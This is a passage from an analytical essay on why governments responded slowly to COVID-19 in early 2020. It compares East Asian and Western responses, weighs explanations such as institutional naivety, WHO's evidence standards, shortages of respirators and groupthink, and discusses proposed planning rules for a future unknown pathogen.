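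Hitoshi Oshitani, the virologist who suggested the slogan, later described the reasoning in a newspaper essay, *What Japan Got Right About Covid-19*. Nine health workers and quarantine officers had caught the virus while dealing with the *Diamond Princess*. An official report attributed the infections to droplets and contaminated surfaces, but Oshitani found it hard to believe that nine trained people had all failed to wash their hands properly. The Munich letter confirmed his suspicion that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. He also knew of a 2017 WHO report on the role of aerosols in influenza, and asked why the new virus should be different. He used the comparison with influenza to identify how the virus might spread, while other officials were misled because they used it to rule possibilities out.

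Oshitani wrote the essay about two years later, so hindsight may have shaped his account, but dated documents support much of it. *Proactive Engagement of the Expert Meeting in Managing the Early Phase* (Saito, Muto and colleagues, 2021) reports that the experts' first public statement, on 24 February, warned against talking face to face with many people at close range. Their document of 9 March added a warning about poorly ventilated spaces. WHO posted that the virus was not airborne 19 days later.

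The advisers also had to overstep their role to reach the public this quickly. The government had asked them only to comment on its agenda, but they published their own proposals and held press conferences, saying they had "crossed the Rubicon". Saito and colleagues, many of whom belonged to the group, concede that this left the public unsure who was making policy.

### Did Japan's cluster tracing work?

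*Clusters of Coronavirus Disease in Communities, Japan, January–April 2020* (Furuse, Sando and colleagues, 2020) identified 61 clusters of five or more people outside households. Hospitals and care facilities accounted for 28, restaurants and bars for 10, workplaces for 8, music events for 7 and gyms for 5. Of the 16 people who probably started a cluster and whose transmission could be dated, only one had a cough at the time.

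These findings support the advice about settings, but they don't show that backward tracing controlled the epidemic. Tanaka (2026), in *Was Japan's cluster-based approach toward coronavirus disease (COVID-19) a fantasy?*, examined the 1,953 cases confirmed by the end of March 2020 and found that only 4% were related to clusters that investigators had found by tracing backwards. Another 45% were related to clusters found by ordinary forward tracing, and 51% to no known cluster.

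Tanaka's count is a serious problem for the official account of how Japan contained its first wave. So low a share would be hard to explain by clusters being stopped early, even though that leaves few cases to count. The count is less damaging to the advice to avoid the three Cs, because investigators could learn which settings were dangerous from clusters found by any method, and the advice could work even if the tracing did not.

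Japan also benefited, by chance, from having widened its surveillance for unknown infections in preparation for the Tokyo Olympics. By 25 February it had confirmed 149 cases, more than France, Germany, Britain and the United States together. Even so, travellers returning from Europe in March brought in more infections than health centres could trace. On 7 April the government declared a state of emergency, under which it could ask people to stay at home but not order them to. When the emergency ended on 25 May, Japan had reported 846 deaths.

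### New Zealand changes its aim

New Zealand began its response with a 2017 influenza plan. Baker (2021), an epidemiologist who pressed for elimination, says the country followed the plan's mitigation strategy until mid-March. New Zealand's Royal Commission into the response judged the plan more favourably. According to The Spinoff's summary of its first report, the plan was useful in the early phases of keeping the virus out and stamping it out, but it was not designed to adapt.

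The case for elimination rested on differences between the virus and influenza. *The End of the Elimination Strategy* gives an R0 of 2.4 for the original strain, against 1.5 for influenza, and an incubation period of about five days, against one or two. The higher R0 made the virus harder to stop, but the longer incubation period gave contact tracers time to reach people before they infected others, which influenza planners had thought impossible.

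Events in China also persuaded Baker. He told the nursing journal Kai Tiaki, in *COVID-19 elimination strategy wins praise* (2020), that he knew the virus could be eliminated once he heard in late February that Wuhan had stopped it "in its tracks". Every government had access to this news, which contradicted the belief that nobody can halt a respiratory pandemic. Italy copied Wuhan's methods within weeks, which showed that a democracy would use them.

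Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced New Zealand's lockdown on 23 March. *New Zealand's COVID‐19 elimination strategy* (Baker, Kvalsvig and Verrall, 2020) reports that the country then had just over 100 cases and no deaths. Britain announced its lockdown on the same day, after several hundred deaths. New Zealand therefore acted no earlier than Britain, but at a much earlier stage of its epidemic. British ministers wanted to protect hospitals, while New Zealand aimed for elimination and kept its restrictions until it had almost no cases. On 8 June, it had no known active cases.

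New Zealand improvised this response, much as Britain did. RNZ (2026) reports that the Royal Commission's second report again found that early elimination had saved lives but that the country was not well prepared. The commission's report added that work on more comprehensive strategies should have begun much earlier.

### Deaths in seven countries

The table's first two columns give rounded counts of government-reported COVID-19 deaths. The 2022 figures for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan come from Hsieh and colleagues. The last column uses WHO's estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without a pandemic. France is included as an example of a middling European country.

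| | Reported deaths per million by end of 2020 | Reported deaths per million by end of 2022 | Excess deaths per million, 2020 and 2021 together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 0.3 | 658 | No WHO estimate |
| New Zealand | 5 | About 450 | Below zero |
| South Korea | 18 | 615 | About 100 |
| Japan | 28 | 450 | Below zero |
| France | About 950 | About 2,400 | About 1,300 |
| UK | Over 1,000 | Over 3,000 | About 2,200 |
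| US | Over 1,000 | Over 3,000 | About 2,800 |

Excess deaths are the fairer comparison because they do not depend on how many people a country tested or how doctors filled in death certificates. They confirm the gap in the first two years. A figure below zero means fewer people died than usual, probably because the same measures also suppressed influenza and other infections. But WHO's estimates end before the large Asian waves of 2022, and Japan had many more deaths than expected that year, so its record for the whole pandemic is worse than the last column suggests.

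The gap between Britain's and Taiwan's reported death rates also narrowed. Britain's was more than 3,000 times Taiwan's at the end of 2020, but only about five times as high two years later. Most infections in Taiwan came in 2022, after the government had relaxed its controls. Hsieh and colleagues blame the lack of a clear plan for that transition and the vulnerability of older people.

Delaying infections still saved many lives. By the end of 2022, Taiwan had confirmed infections equal to 38% of its population. If 1% of those infections had been fatal, as in England at the start of the first wave, about 3,800 people per million would have died, but the actual figure was 658. Part of the difference is due to Omicron, which caused most of the infections and was milder than the original strain. Much of the rest is due to vaccines, which Taiwan's residents could get before they were exposed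 to the virus.

### Was it experience of SARS?

The usual explanation for these results is that East Asia had learned from SARS. If institutional naivety was the problem, experience of a similar threat should have improved the response, so the SARS explanation is also a test of the naivety idea.

New Zealand and Japan did well without having had a SARS outbreak, so that experience was not necessary. Toronto and Singapore, which both had serious outbreaks in 2003, show that it was not sufficient either.

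Toronto had the largest SARS outbreak outside Asia, and 44 people died in Canada. A public inquiry then told Ontario not to wait for scientific certainty before protecting health workers. Ontario stockpiled tens of millions of N95 respirators but let most of them expire without replacing them. By the end of 2020 the province had reported more than 4,500 COVID-19 deaths, most among care-home residents. That is about 300 per million people, well below the British rate but more than ten times Japan's.

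Singapore's experience with SARS was partly misleading. Wei and colleagues describe its methods up to mid-March 2020. A suspected case needed both respiratory symptoms and a known exposure. Tracers looked for contacts only from the day a patient fell ill, and tested contacts who developed symptoms. Singapore did not test people without symptoms, apart from some high-risk groups. These rules would have suited SARS well, but Singapore kept them even as its own investigators were finding presymptomatic infections. The government also advised healthy people not to wear masks, and reversed this advice only in April.

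By then the virus was spreading through dormitories housing about 320,000 migrant workers, often a dozen or more to a room. Nearly half of them had caught it by the end of the year. Few died, mainly because they were young, and Singapore reported 29 deaths in 2020. This was level 2 naivety in the terms taken from ecology, because officials took the threat seriously from January but looked for it in the way that had worked against SARS.

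However, these cases do not show that experience was useless. Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Vietnam all had SARS outbreaks and very few deaths in 2020, and South Korea had learned from MERS. Most of Europe had no such experience and did worse. But the effect of experience is hard to separate from other factors, because the experienced places were also close to China, had early reason for alarm, and in many cases had a habit of wearing masks. Toronto is almost the only place far from China that had this experience, and one city is weak evidence.

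How each place used its experience also mattered. South Korea wrote a legal procedure and practised using it, and Taiwan set up a command structure that it could activate in a day, whereas Ontario had only a report and a warehouse. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* suggests that recency played a part in South Korea, where people followed health advice more closely in 2020 than they had during MERS. By then, SARS was 17 years in the past, and many of the officials who had dealt with it must have retired.

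### Islands, timing, trust and state capacity

Being an island makes it easier to control arrivals, but governments still had to choose to do so. Taiwan, Japan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea is almost one for travellers because its land border is closed. Britain is also an island, but it had little border control in March 2020, when travellers from Europe were bringing in the virus. Vietnam has long land borders, including one with China, yet it had confirmed only 270 cases by 24 April.

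Timing is harder to discount as an explanation. New Zealand confirmed its first case on 28 February, when Italy already had a large outbreak, and its government could watch Europe for nearly a month before deciding. Lombardy had no such warning. Some of New Zealand's success must also be due to its remoteness, and it would be unfair to attribute the whole difference from Italy to judgement. Britain is a better comparison because its ministers also watched Italy, though with less lead time before their own epidemic.

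Trust probably mattered most where governments relied on requests. Japan could not enforce its advice, yet people went out less. Imai and colleagues suggest that social pressure and customs such as bowing instead of shaking hands helped. Su and Han say that people in Taiwan saw masks as a courtesy to others. This doesn't fully explain the gap with Britain, because many people there had also cut their contacts before the lockdown. Japan also has one of the world's oldest populations, which should have raised its death rate.

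State capacity is a weaker explanation than it seems. Britain and the United States were much richer than Vietnam and had ranked near the top of the world for pandemic preparedness. They lacked specific things they had the means to provide, such as enough contact tracers or a quick way to approve tests.

The successful countries didn't all choose the same strategy either. *We should learn from the Asia–Pacific responses to COVID-19* (Patel and Sridhar, 2020) attributed the region's success largely to urgent action to eliminate local transmission. This fits New Zealand and Taiwan. But Japan's advisers had concluded by February that containment would be too difficult, and Japan's death rate was still a small fraction of Britain's. The successful governments all acted while cases were few, and their main measures worked even when infected people felt well.

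### Hong Kong in 2022

SARS killed 299 people in Hong Kong in 2003, and the city afterwards set up a centre for disease control. Hong Kong responded early to COVID-19 and kept the virus out for long periods by strictly quarantining travellers, tracing contacts and isolating every known case. By the end of 2021 the city of more than seven million had reported 213 deaths from COVID-19, fewer than from SARS.

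The omicron variant got past Hong Kong's controls in January 2022 and spread too fast for contact tracers to keep up. About 9,000 people died by the end of April. That is roughly 1,200 deaths per million people in four months, similar to Britain's rate for all of 2020. For some weeks Hong Kong had the highest death rate in the world.

Vaccines had been available for almost a year, but most people over 80 had not had two doses when the wave began. Many older people feared side effects and saw little to gain from vaccination when there was almost no virus in the city. The city's success in suppressing the virus had therefore made its population more vulnerable to the first outbreak that officials could not stop. The government also kept sending patients with mild or no symptoms to hospitals and isolation centres. This had been sensible with a few cases a day, but once there were thousands it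 took up beds and staff, and old people waited for treatment on trolleys outside in the cold.

New Zealand had faced the same problem a few months earlier. The New Zealand Royal Commission of Inquiry (2026) describes how more transmissible variants and public fatigue made elimination steadily harder to sustain. The government gave up on elimination in October 2021, during an outbreak of the delta variant, and used the remaining restrictions to gain time for vaccination. Omicron reached New Zealand and Hong Kong at about the same time, but most older New Zealanders had been vaccinated by then, and New Zealand's death rate was far lower.

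Hong Kong's officials had two years of experience with the virus, so ordinary inexperience cannot explain their mistake. Their plan assumed that they could stop every outbreak, and that assumption had held until the virus changed.

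## Competing explanations of the delay

Hong Kong's officials made a serious mistake after two years' experience with the virus, so inexperience is not the only thing that stops an institution from adapting. Several other explanations fit the delays of early 2020, and more than one often fits the same delay. The best way to choose between them is to look for events that only one of them predicts.

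| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Naivety | Officials discount findings that do not fit influenza or SARS, even when acting on them would be cheap |
| Evidence standards and role | Bodies that certify expert consensus lag behind bodies whose job is to warn or decide |
| Scarcity | Advice changes when supplies recover, and is sound wherever nothing is scarce |
| Leadership and optimism | Governments with the same advice but different leaders respond differently |
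| Information withheld by China | The delay ends soon after the information comes out |
| Groupthink and narrow expertise | Insiders keep quiet or lose the argument, and people from other fields see the problem sooner |
| Honest uncertainty | Officials admit that they are unsure, and revise their advice as evidence arrives |

### Withheld information and honest uncertainty

Chinese authorities admitted on 20 January that the virus spread between people, after withholding information for weeks, according to Boston Review's *How Did We Fare on COVID-19?*. An epidemic that doubles every three to six days grows between 11-fold and 128-fold in three weeks, so the secrecy may have done more harm than any later delay. But secrecy can't explain what other governments did after 20 January. Taiwan had also tightened its border checks on 31 December, when it knew little more than anyone else. And China's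 health minister warned that people could spread the virus during incubation when Western agencies still doubted it.

Real uncertainty about the virus outlasted the secrecy. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski told Fox in *Most Important Covid-19 Policy?* that the virus fell in an "awkward place" between SARS, which established measures could contain, and influenza, which they could not. Nobody could have known in January exactly where it fell. Hallett similarly acknowledges that ministers at first had to decide without access to data, and that "there was often no right answer" (quoted in Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

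Officials' statements give mixed support to the idea that uncertainty was the main cause of the delay. British advisers sounded uncertain in late January, when they spoke of limited evidence for symptomless spread, but in March WHO labelled its denial of airborne spread a "FACT". Uncertainty is also not a reason to wait, since even a one in three chance that a virus is airborne is a good reason to open the windows.

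### WHO as a certifier of consensus

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, gave a journalist five reasons for WHO's slowness over aerosols, which he later published in *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (Sandman, 2022). He first argues that WHO tries to give early warning of outbreaks, but on scientific questions it certifies what most experts already believe, so its statements lag when knowledge changes quickly. Sandman thinks this is arguably "more a feature than a bug", because governments need a reliable summary from somebody. In early 2020 most specialists in infectious disease did not think aerosols mattered, and the engineers who knew better were not part of the discussion.

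WHO's certifying role explains why it would be late even if nobody there had made a conceptual mistake. Japan's expert group, whose job was instead to advise its government, had warned about poorly ventilated spaces before WHO issued its denial. But CDC and Public Health England also advised governments, and they were about as slow as WHO. The certifying role doesn't explain WHO's tone either, because a body that reports expert opinion can report that experts disagree. Sandman would have accepted the second sentence of WHO's post, about droplets, if it had begun "Most experts believe" and mentioned breathing.

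He attributes the tone to a second habit, common throughout public health, of sounding most certain when people are most frightened. A third habit is reluctance to admit a change of mind. In 2005 WHO's member states adopted five of six draft guidelines on communicating during outbreaks but rejected the sixth, which was to acknowledge mistakes and apologise for them.

Sandman distinguishes between being slow to change one's mind and being slow to tell anyone. Only the first is naivety, and outsiders can rarely tell the two apart. WHO was probably slow in both ways. By November 2020 it was promoting ventilation, which suggests that its staff had largely accepted airborne spread, but it did not plainly use the word "airborne" for another 13 months.

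The fourth explanation is that WHO feared raising another false alarm. It had warned about bird flu, SARS, MERS and swine flu, and none of them became the catastrophe people feared. After the mild pandemic of 2009, European politicians accused WHO of exaggerating to help drug companies sell vaccines. An airborne virus is much more frightening than one that spreads on surfaces, so officials who wanted to avoid panic had a motive to play down aerosols. Sandman infers this motive from WHO's history and cites no internal documents. If he is right, WHO's experience of other threats did mislead it, as the naivety explanation holds. But the lesson it had learned concerned its own reputation, so better data on aerosols would not have corrected it.

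His last reason is that agencies choose and weigh evidence to suit the behaviour they want from the public. The clearest case is the advice on masks during the shortage.

### Did the advice change when supplies recovered?

The UK did have a shortage of respirators. According to CATA, its stockpiles held 2.59 million respirators on 3 March 2020, compared with 67.86 million surgical masks. If 300,000 health workers had each used two respirators a day, the stock would have lasted just over four days. The stockpile was built under the influenza plan, so the shortage was partly a result of earlier naivety.

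If the shortage explains why most hospital staff had only surgical masks, the rule should have changed once respirators were available. In September 2020 the British government said that by November it would have four months' stock of the protective equipment it considered critical. It eventually bought far too much. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's procurement report, published in July 2026, covers about £14.9 billion of spending. *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE* (Krol, 2026) gives the report's figure of almost £10 billion, nearly two thirds of the total. *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes that money as wasted on defective or unused equipment. The rule on respirators nevertheless stayed in place until January 2022. Quebec also kept its ban on wider use when it had enough N95s.

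One weakness of this test is that the government presumably calculated how many respirators it needed from the existing rule, so it may not have had enough for a broader one. Surplus gowns and faulty masks would not have helped, and staff also needed fit testing. A scientific paper in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence advised that wider respirator use might be necessary in some situations, and listed supply, training and fit testing as conditions. Officials could likewise have said publicly that respirators would help but that there were too few.

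Agencies acknowledged that other equipment, such as ventilators, was also scarce in March 2020, but nobody told the public that ventilators did not work. Scarcity also doesn't fit the timing, because WHO had limited its airborne precautions to certain procedures in its first guidance on 10 January, before the worldwide shortage. A shortage of respirators also doesn't explain why agencies were slow to promote fresh air.

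Scarcity explains the early advice to the American public much better. According to The Rheumatologist's *Honesty & Trust*, Fauci initially told people they did not need masks, because he was concerned they would buy up medical masks and leave clinicians without any. Even here, though, the CDC reversed the advice while hospitals were still desperate for masks.

### Leaders and their assurances

Many people blame the delay on leaders such as Boris Johnson and Donald Trump. The UK allows a rough test of this, because it had four governments led by different parties. Dunton reports that Hallett found all four failed to appreciate the scale of the threat in early 2020. Johnson's optimism is a poor explanation for similar failures in all four governments. They shared the influenza plan, much of the scientific advice, and the misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. They were not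 fully independent, though, since the three smaller governments relied on the UK government for money and for some decisions.

Leadership explains much more of what happened that autumn. By then every government knew that people without symptoms could spread the virus, and scientists had been predicting a second wave since the spring. Hallett calls it "inexcusable" that many of the same failings recurred. The four nations' responses also differed. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Wales, where local restrictions failed and the government probably relaxed other measures too soon, had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four between August and December. In Northern Ireland, hostility between ministers produced an incoherent policy on short lockdowns. Naivety should fade as an institution learns about the threat, so it does not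 explain well the mistakes that governments repeated after six months of experience.

### Groupthink and narrow expertise

The Inquiry's first report describes British planning before 2020 as groupthink, the tendency of a close group to stop questioning what its members all believe. According to The Independent, the report found that advisers lacked "sufficient freedom and autonomy to express dissenting views" and that ministers did not challenge the advice enough. This is consistent with nobody remembering a debate about planning for a pandemic other than influenza.

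This explanation fits the later dispute over hospital masks less well, because people did speak up. Barry Jones of CATA told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that on 14 April 2020 a group of environmental modellers advised SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, that the virus probably spread by aerosol and that the boundary between aerosols and droplets was 100 micrometres, not 5. Jones says that officials ignored them. In December 2020 a Public Health England representative argued for respirators inside the committee that wrote the hospital guidance. Public Health England's *Use of FFP3 respirators for all suspected and confirmed COVID-19 patients* (2025), which the Inquiry later released, is dated the next day. However, the people who made the decision came mostly from one discipline. The Inquiry evidently saw this as a problem, because it recommended broadening the committee's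 membership, according to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 3 report*.

Groupthink also doesn't explain which belief a group will adopt. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, praised Macedo and Lee's *In Covid's Wake*, which accuses governments of doing too much, as a devastating study of groupthink. Francis Collins, who ran the US National Institutes of Health during the pandemic, similarly said that public health people have a "very narrow view of what the right decision is", as quoted by Penn LDI. He meant that they attach infinite value to saving a life and none to the disruption this causes. A closed group can therefore persist in doing either too little or too much, and something else must explain why it made that mistake in the first place.

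Jimenez and colleagues think a century-old conceptual error helped delay recognition of airborne spread. They add this to explanations based on cost, stockpiles and professional interests, and they also suspect groupthink and defensiveness. Several of them had campaigned against WHO's position, so they had reason to prefer an account in which their opponents were dogmatic. But their account, unlike those based on shortages and politics, explains why specialists with no budget to protect, such as journal reviewers, wrongly argued that infection at close range implies droplet spread, as Langmuir had 70 years earlier.

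### The case that the old plans were right

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, think the main mistake was the opposite one. *In Covid's Wake* (Macedo and Lee (2025)) argues that governments had sensible plans and departed from them under the influence of Wuhan's lockdown. Lee blames panic, and then "wishful thinking" by officials who assumed the measures would work and did not review evidence to the contrary (Princeton SPIA (2025)).

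Their first premise is about what officials knew beforehand. *A timely evaluation of Covid restrictions*, in Position Papers, quotes a passage saying that "no Western pandemic plans" recommended lockdowns, long school closures or mass testing and tracing. In their Boston Review essay, Macedo and Lee cite the low ratings for evidence in WHO's 2019 guidance and a 2006 Institute of Medicine review of American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic. The institute, which advises the US government, found that deaths were only "weakly associated" with measures such as school and theatre closures, which an earlier study had credited with halving peak death rates. Several planners also warned about costs and predicted that politicians would feel pressure to use unproven measures.

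Most of these documents were about influenza, which limits what they can show. Macedo and Lee's strongest evidence is therefore a September 2019 report from Johns Hopkins University, which covered any severe respiratory pathogen. It described quarantine as perhaps the measure least likely to work, and recommended that planners weigh each measure's social harms beforehand.

A low evidence rating means that nobody knows whether a measure works, not that it fails. There was no better evidence for the plan of letting the virus spread while people washed their hands. In its guidance, WHO also allowed for closing schools and workplaces in the worst pandemics, so it was less opposed to such measures than the critics suggest.

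There was also new evidence by March. Infections had fallen in Wuhan, and on 11 March WHO's director-general said that several countries had shown they could suppress the virus. This evidence was weak by the standards of a trial because China had taken many measures at once, but the older plans also rested on weak evidence, most of it about a different virus.

Macedo and Lee quote American experts who dismissed China's lockdowns at the time. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law, said that such lockdowns were "very rare and never effective", and Fauci doubted that shutting down a city would have much effect. Macedo and Lee treat these quotations as evidence of a sound view that experts soon abandoned. The quotations are equally good evidence of naivety, because both men were judging a new virus by what had happened with earlier ones.

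### Did stricter American states do better?

Macedo and Lee's second premise is that the measures did not detectably reduce deaths, and their best evidence comes from the American states. States with Democratic governors kept schools closed for longer and kept stay-at-home orders in place for 73 days on average, compared with 28 in states with Republican governors. Yet by April 2021, when every adult could get a vaccine, the two groups had almost the same death rate. The rates diverged only after that, and by January 2023 Republican-leaning states, where fewer people were vaccinated, had nearly 30% more deaths per person. Lee told Harvard Gazette (2025) that the pre-vaccine difference was not statistically significant even after adjusting for age, obesity and insurance.

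In their reply to critics, Macedo and Lee cite two other studies with similar results. One, of 29 European countries, found no link between the strictness of measures and excess deaths. In the other, Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel ran nearly 100,000 statistical models on data from 181 countries and found no clear pattern. Macedo and Lee call the benefits "unproven" rather than nonexistent, and say that measures with such high costs needed proof.

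People also protect themselves without orders, which makes the effect of lockdowns hard to estimate. *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) points out that a lockdown's effect must be measured against what people would have done without it. Suppose that one state's orders cut contacts by 45%, while frightened residents of another state cut theirs by 40% without orders. The two states will have similar death rates, and both will have far fewer deaths than if everyone had carried on as usual. Comparing them measures only the effect of the additional 5 percentage points.

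Adam Gaffney, a critical care doctor near Boston, argued in his Boston Review response that reducing contacts must have mattered, because influenza and other common respiratory viruses almost disappeared in the first year. Macedo and Lee reply that this inference fails because the coronavirus did not disappear. But fewer contacts can explain both observations. If influenza has an R0 of 1.5 and the coronavirus has an R0 of 2.5, cutting contacts by 40% lowers their reproduction numbers to 0.9 and 1.5. Influenza then dies out, while the coronavirus keeps spreading, but more slowly. Macedo and Lee also suggest that the new virus may have crowded out the others, which is possible but does not seem necessary to explain their decline.

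Slower spread saved lives because vaccines were on the way. Gaffney cites a study of blood donors that found four in five Americans had still not caught the virus in May 2021. Nearly everyone eventually caught it, but most did so after they could be vaccinated. Weitz, in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid*, calculates that the virus could have killed more than two million Americans if 80% had caught it and 1% of them had died. The actual toll was over 1.2 million. The comparison shows how many people were at risk of dying, but not how much government orders contributed to the lower toll.

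Other critics dispute the reading of the research. Science-Based Medicine says that some studies do link strict measures to fewer excess deaths, and The Nation (2025) accuses Macedo and Lee of casually dismissing an enormous literature. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health* estimates that 300,000 American deaths could have been averted before vaccines through choices by policymakers and the public, generally short of lockdowns. Hallett concluded that the British lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives", but Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, doubt that full lockdowns were needed to reverse the British waves.

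These positions are closer than their tone suggests. Most of the critics say less contact saved lives, and Macedo and Lee say nobody has shown that stricter and longer orders saved lives. The state data support Macedo and Lee on that narrower point, at least for the period after the first few weeks.

The data are much less informative about delay, because forty-three governors issued stay-at-home orders within three weeks of 19 March 2020, leaving little variation in timing to study. Lee told Penn LDI that states that acted sooner did no better, but the date of an order is a poor measure of how early it came in a state's epidemic. New York's epidemic was much further along than most states' when it issued its order. No American state tried what Taiwan had done in January. Macedo and Lee cite Japan as a success with light restrictions and little contact tracing, although cluster tracing was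 central to Japan's official strategy.

### Disinfected surfaces, closed parks and closed schools

People on both sides of this argument agree about some of the excesses. Officials were reluctant to discourage people from cleaning surfaces, despite what Sandman calls "virtually no evidence" that surfaces spread much infection. Jimenez and colleagues also cite the plastic screens put up in shops and offices, which do little against aerosols and may make matters worse. In the ecological terms used earlier, these measures are closer to level 2, a wrong response, than to level 4, because people were not overdoing something useful. The time and money could have gone into ventilation.

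Governments also closed parks and beaches and taped off playgrounds. The political theorist Jonathan White writes in Boston Review that these measures were "hard to square with known patterns of viral transmission". Gaffney, who thinks governments should have done much more overall, agrees that closing outdoor spaces wholesale did more harm than good. The philosophers O'Connor and Weatherall, who otherwise defend much of the response, accept that officials wrongly treated beaches and playgrounds as riskier than work or church.

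The mistaken belief that the virus spread mainly through large droplets may have made officials too strict about beaches and parks, as well as too relaxed about indoor air. If large droplets carry a virus, two people a metre apart face a similar risk on a beach and in a bar. If aerosols carry it, the beach is far safer because the wind disperses them. Officials probably had other motives too, since closing a beach is a visible way of taking action.

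Long school closures are the strongest example of level 4, a severe restriction that continued after others had found milder ones adequate. By 17 May 2020, children in 22 European countries had been back at school for several weeks, and education ministers heard there was no evidence of a significant rise in infections. Nearly half of American public schools were still closed in March 2021, according to the Harvard Gazette. Macedo and Lee describe lasting learning losses, worst among poor children. The Princeton letter calls their review of the science seriously flawed but finds their argument about schools more compelling.

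The first school closures had some basis in the influenza plans, because children spread influenza readily and modellers had given them special attention. That can't explain closures a year later, but there is evidence for a political explanation. Macedo and Lee cite Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger, who found that support for Trump and weak teachers' unions best predicted which districts reopened, while the severity of the local epidemic made almost no difference.

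Macedo and Lee also blame the "laptop class", professionals who could work from home and were spared the hardships. A law journal review, *Reflections and Revisionism*, says their criticisms "often bite" but finds some tension between them and the emphasis on partisanship. Gaffney adds that working-class parents and people of colour were more supportive of closing schools because they were more likely to have lost someone to the virus.

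### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible, because they apply to different weeks or to different parts of one decision. Secrecy in China and honest uncertainty account for most of the delay before 20 January. Naivety best explains why testing rules covered only travellers from China, and why health agencies so confidently doubted spread by people without symptoms. Optimism and false assurances then made it easier for ministers not to ask questions, and by the autumn of 2020 the main failures were political.

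The rule on hospital masks had several causes. Specialists already believed that only certain procedures produced dangerous aerosol, and this belief was convenient during the shortage because it let officials ration respirators without acknowledging that anyone was unprotected. When supplies recovered, a committee with narrow expertise kept the rule, and by then changing it would have meant admitting that staff had worked for a year with too little protection. If respirators had been plentiful in March 2020, the rule would probably have been much the same at first, but easier to change later.

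Naivety and honest uncertainty are competing explanations for the inaction of February 2020. In the documents, officials sometimes called a possibility unlikely because earlier viruses had not behaved that way, which supports naivety, and sometimes said they did not know, which supports uncertainty. Some agencies made both kinds of statement.

Macedo and Lee's criticism is also partly compatible with the charge of delay. A government can act too late and then do too much for too long, and acting late makes severe measures more likely. However, the two sides cannot both be right about the influenza plans. A government that followed them in February 2020 would not have traced contacts or quarantined travellers, and Taiwan relied on both measures to get through that year with seven deaths and no lockdown.

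## Rules proposed for a threat of unknown kind

In January 2020 health officials had plans for influenza and for SARS, but neither fitted the new virus. Inquiries and scientists have since proposed rules for the weeks before anyone knows how a new disease behaves. Some are meant to stop officials from dismissing a possibility too early, and others help them decide how much to do about it.

### Assume every plausible route

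One proposal reverses the burden of proof that Chapin set in 1910. Hallett (2026) recommends in the Module 3 report that hospital guidance account for each plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule it out. Under this rule, hospitals in March 2020 would have had to protect staff on ordinary wards against aerosols. Officials who wanted to withdraw that protection would have needed evidence that the virus did not spread through the air.

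Someone still has to judge which routes are plausible. Many infection control specialists in 2020 thought airborne spread was unlikely outside a few procedures, so a committee of them could have followed the rule and written much the same guidance. Hallett therefore wants the committee to include experts in the science of transmission and to explain the reasons for each precaution, so that staff can see whether a rule on masks came from evidence or from a shortage. Hallett also asks the four nations to revise their infection control manuals so that hospitals consider the setting and how transmissible a disease is, as well as the procedure.

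CATA points out that the report never mentions the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty doesn't justify delaying protection. The recommendation also doesn't specify how much protection to provide against a plausible route of transmission. A hospital could account for airborne spread by opening windows or by giving everyone a respirator, at very different costs.

### Plan for more than one disease

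In the Module 1 report of 2024, Hallett recommended a single strategy for civil emergencies covering the whole system, including schools and the economy. Hallett also wanted risk assessments to use a range of scenarios. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter notes that a government review had criticised over-reliance on single scenarios in 2010. The 2017 national risk register still allowed for at most 100 deaths from a new infection such as SARS, which Spiegelhalter calls "the underestimate of the century".

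British planners now also sort diseases by how they spread. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) lists five main routes: respiratory, oral, touch, blood or sexual contact, and vectors such as mosquitoes. Planners can prepare to control insects or withdraw contaminated food without knowing which pathogen will come next.

Planning by route of transmission is better than planning for influenza alone, but it would have helped little in 2020 because influenza, SARS and COVID-19 are all respiratory diseases. The Department of Health and Social Care also puts droplets and aerosols together under the respiratory route, so the category doesn't settle which of them spreads a disease, the question that divided British hospitals. The older plans failed mainly because of the speed of transmission and the share of it that occurs before or without symptoms (theta). Planners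 could sort respiratory diseases by these too. One plan might cover a disease that spreads slowly but before symptoms appear, and another a disease that spreads quickly but only after they appear.

Thomas House, a mathematician who advised the government on modelling, gives a related reason to sort threats by their properties. He thinks it makes little sense to say that Britain prepared for influenza and not for COVID-19, because officials never meant to treat every coronavirus like SARS or every influenza pandemic like the mild one of 2009.

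### Bring in outsiders to challenge the plan

Module 1 also recommends red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in a plan before ministers rely on it. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who sat on SAGE, compares them to peer review. He told the Science Media Centre that advisers had mostly answered the questions the government put to them, which narrowed the options. A red team would therefore need permission to challenge those questions. Mark Woolhouse, another epidemiologist, would go further and have advisers give ministers several scenarios instead of one consensus.

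British officials had already failed to act on good challenges, both after Exercise Alice and in the December 2020 debate over hospital masks. They could also fail to act on a red team's challenges unless someone has to answer them in public by a deadline. For exercises, Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months and, within six months, an action plan that names who will do what.

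### Test people who do not fit the case definition

Officials can check a case definition by testing some people who do not meet it. Chu's team did this in Seattle, and Taiwan did it with pneumonia patients. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 hospital patients with no known exposure, and three have the virus. If the test wrongly flags one uninfected person in 500, about five patients will test positive, three of them correctly. A different test can then confirm which of the five are infected, and any confirmed case shows that the definition is too narrow.

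Finding no infections is also useful. If all 1,000 patients test negative and the test misses few infections, officials can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 such patients are infected.

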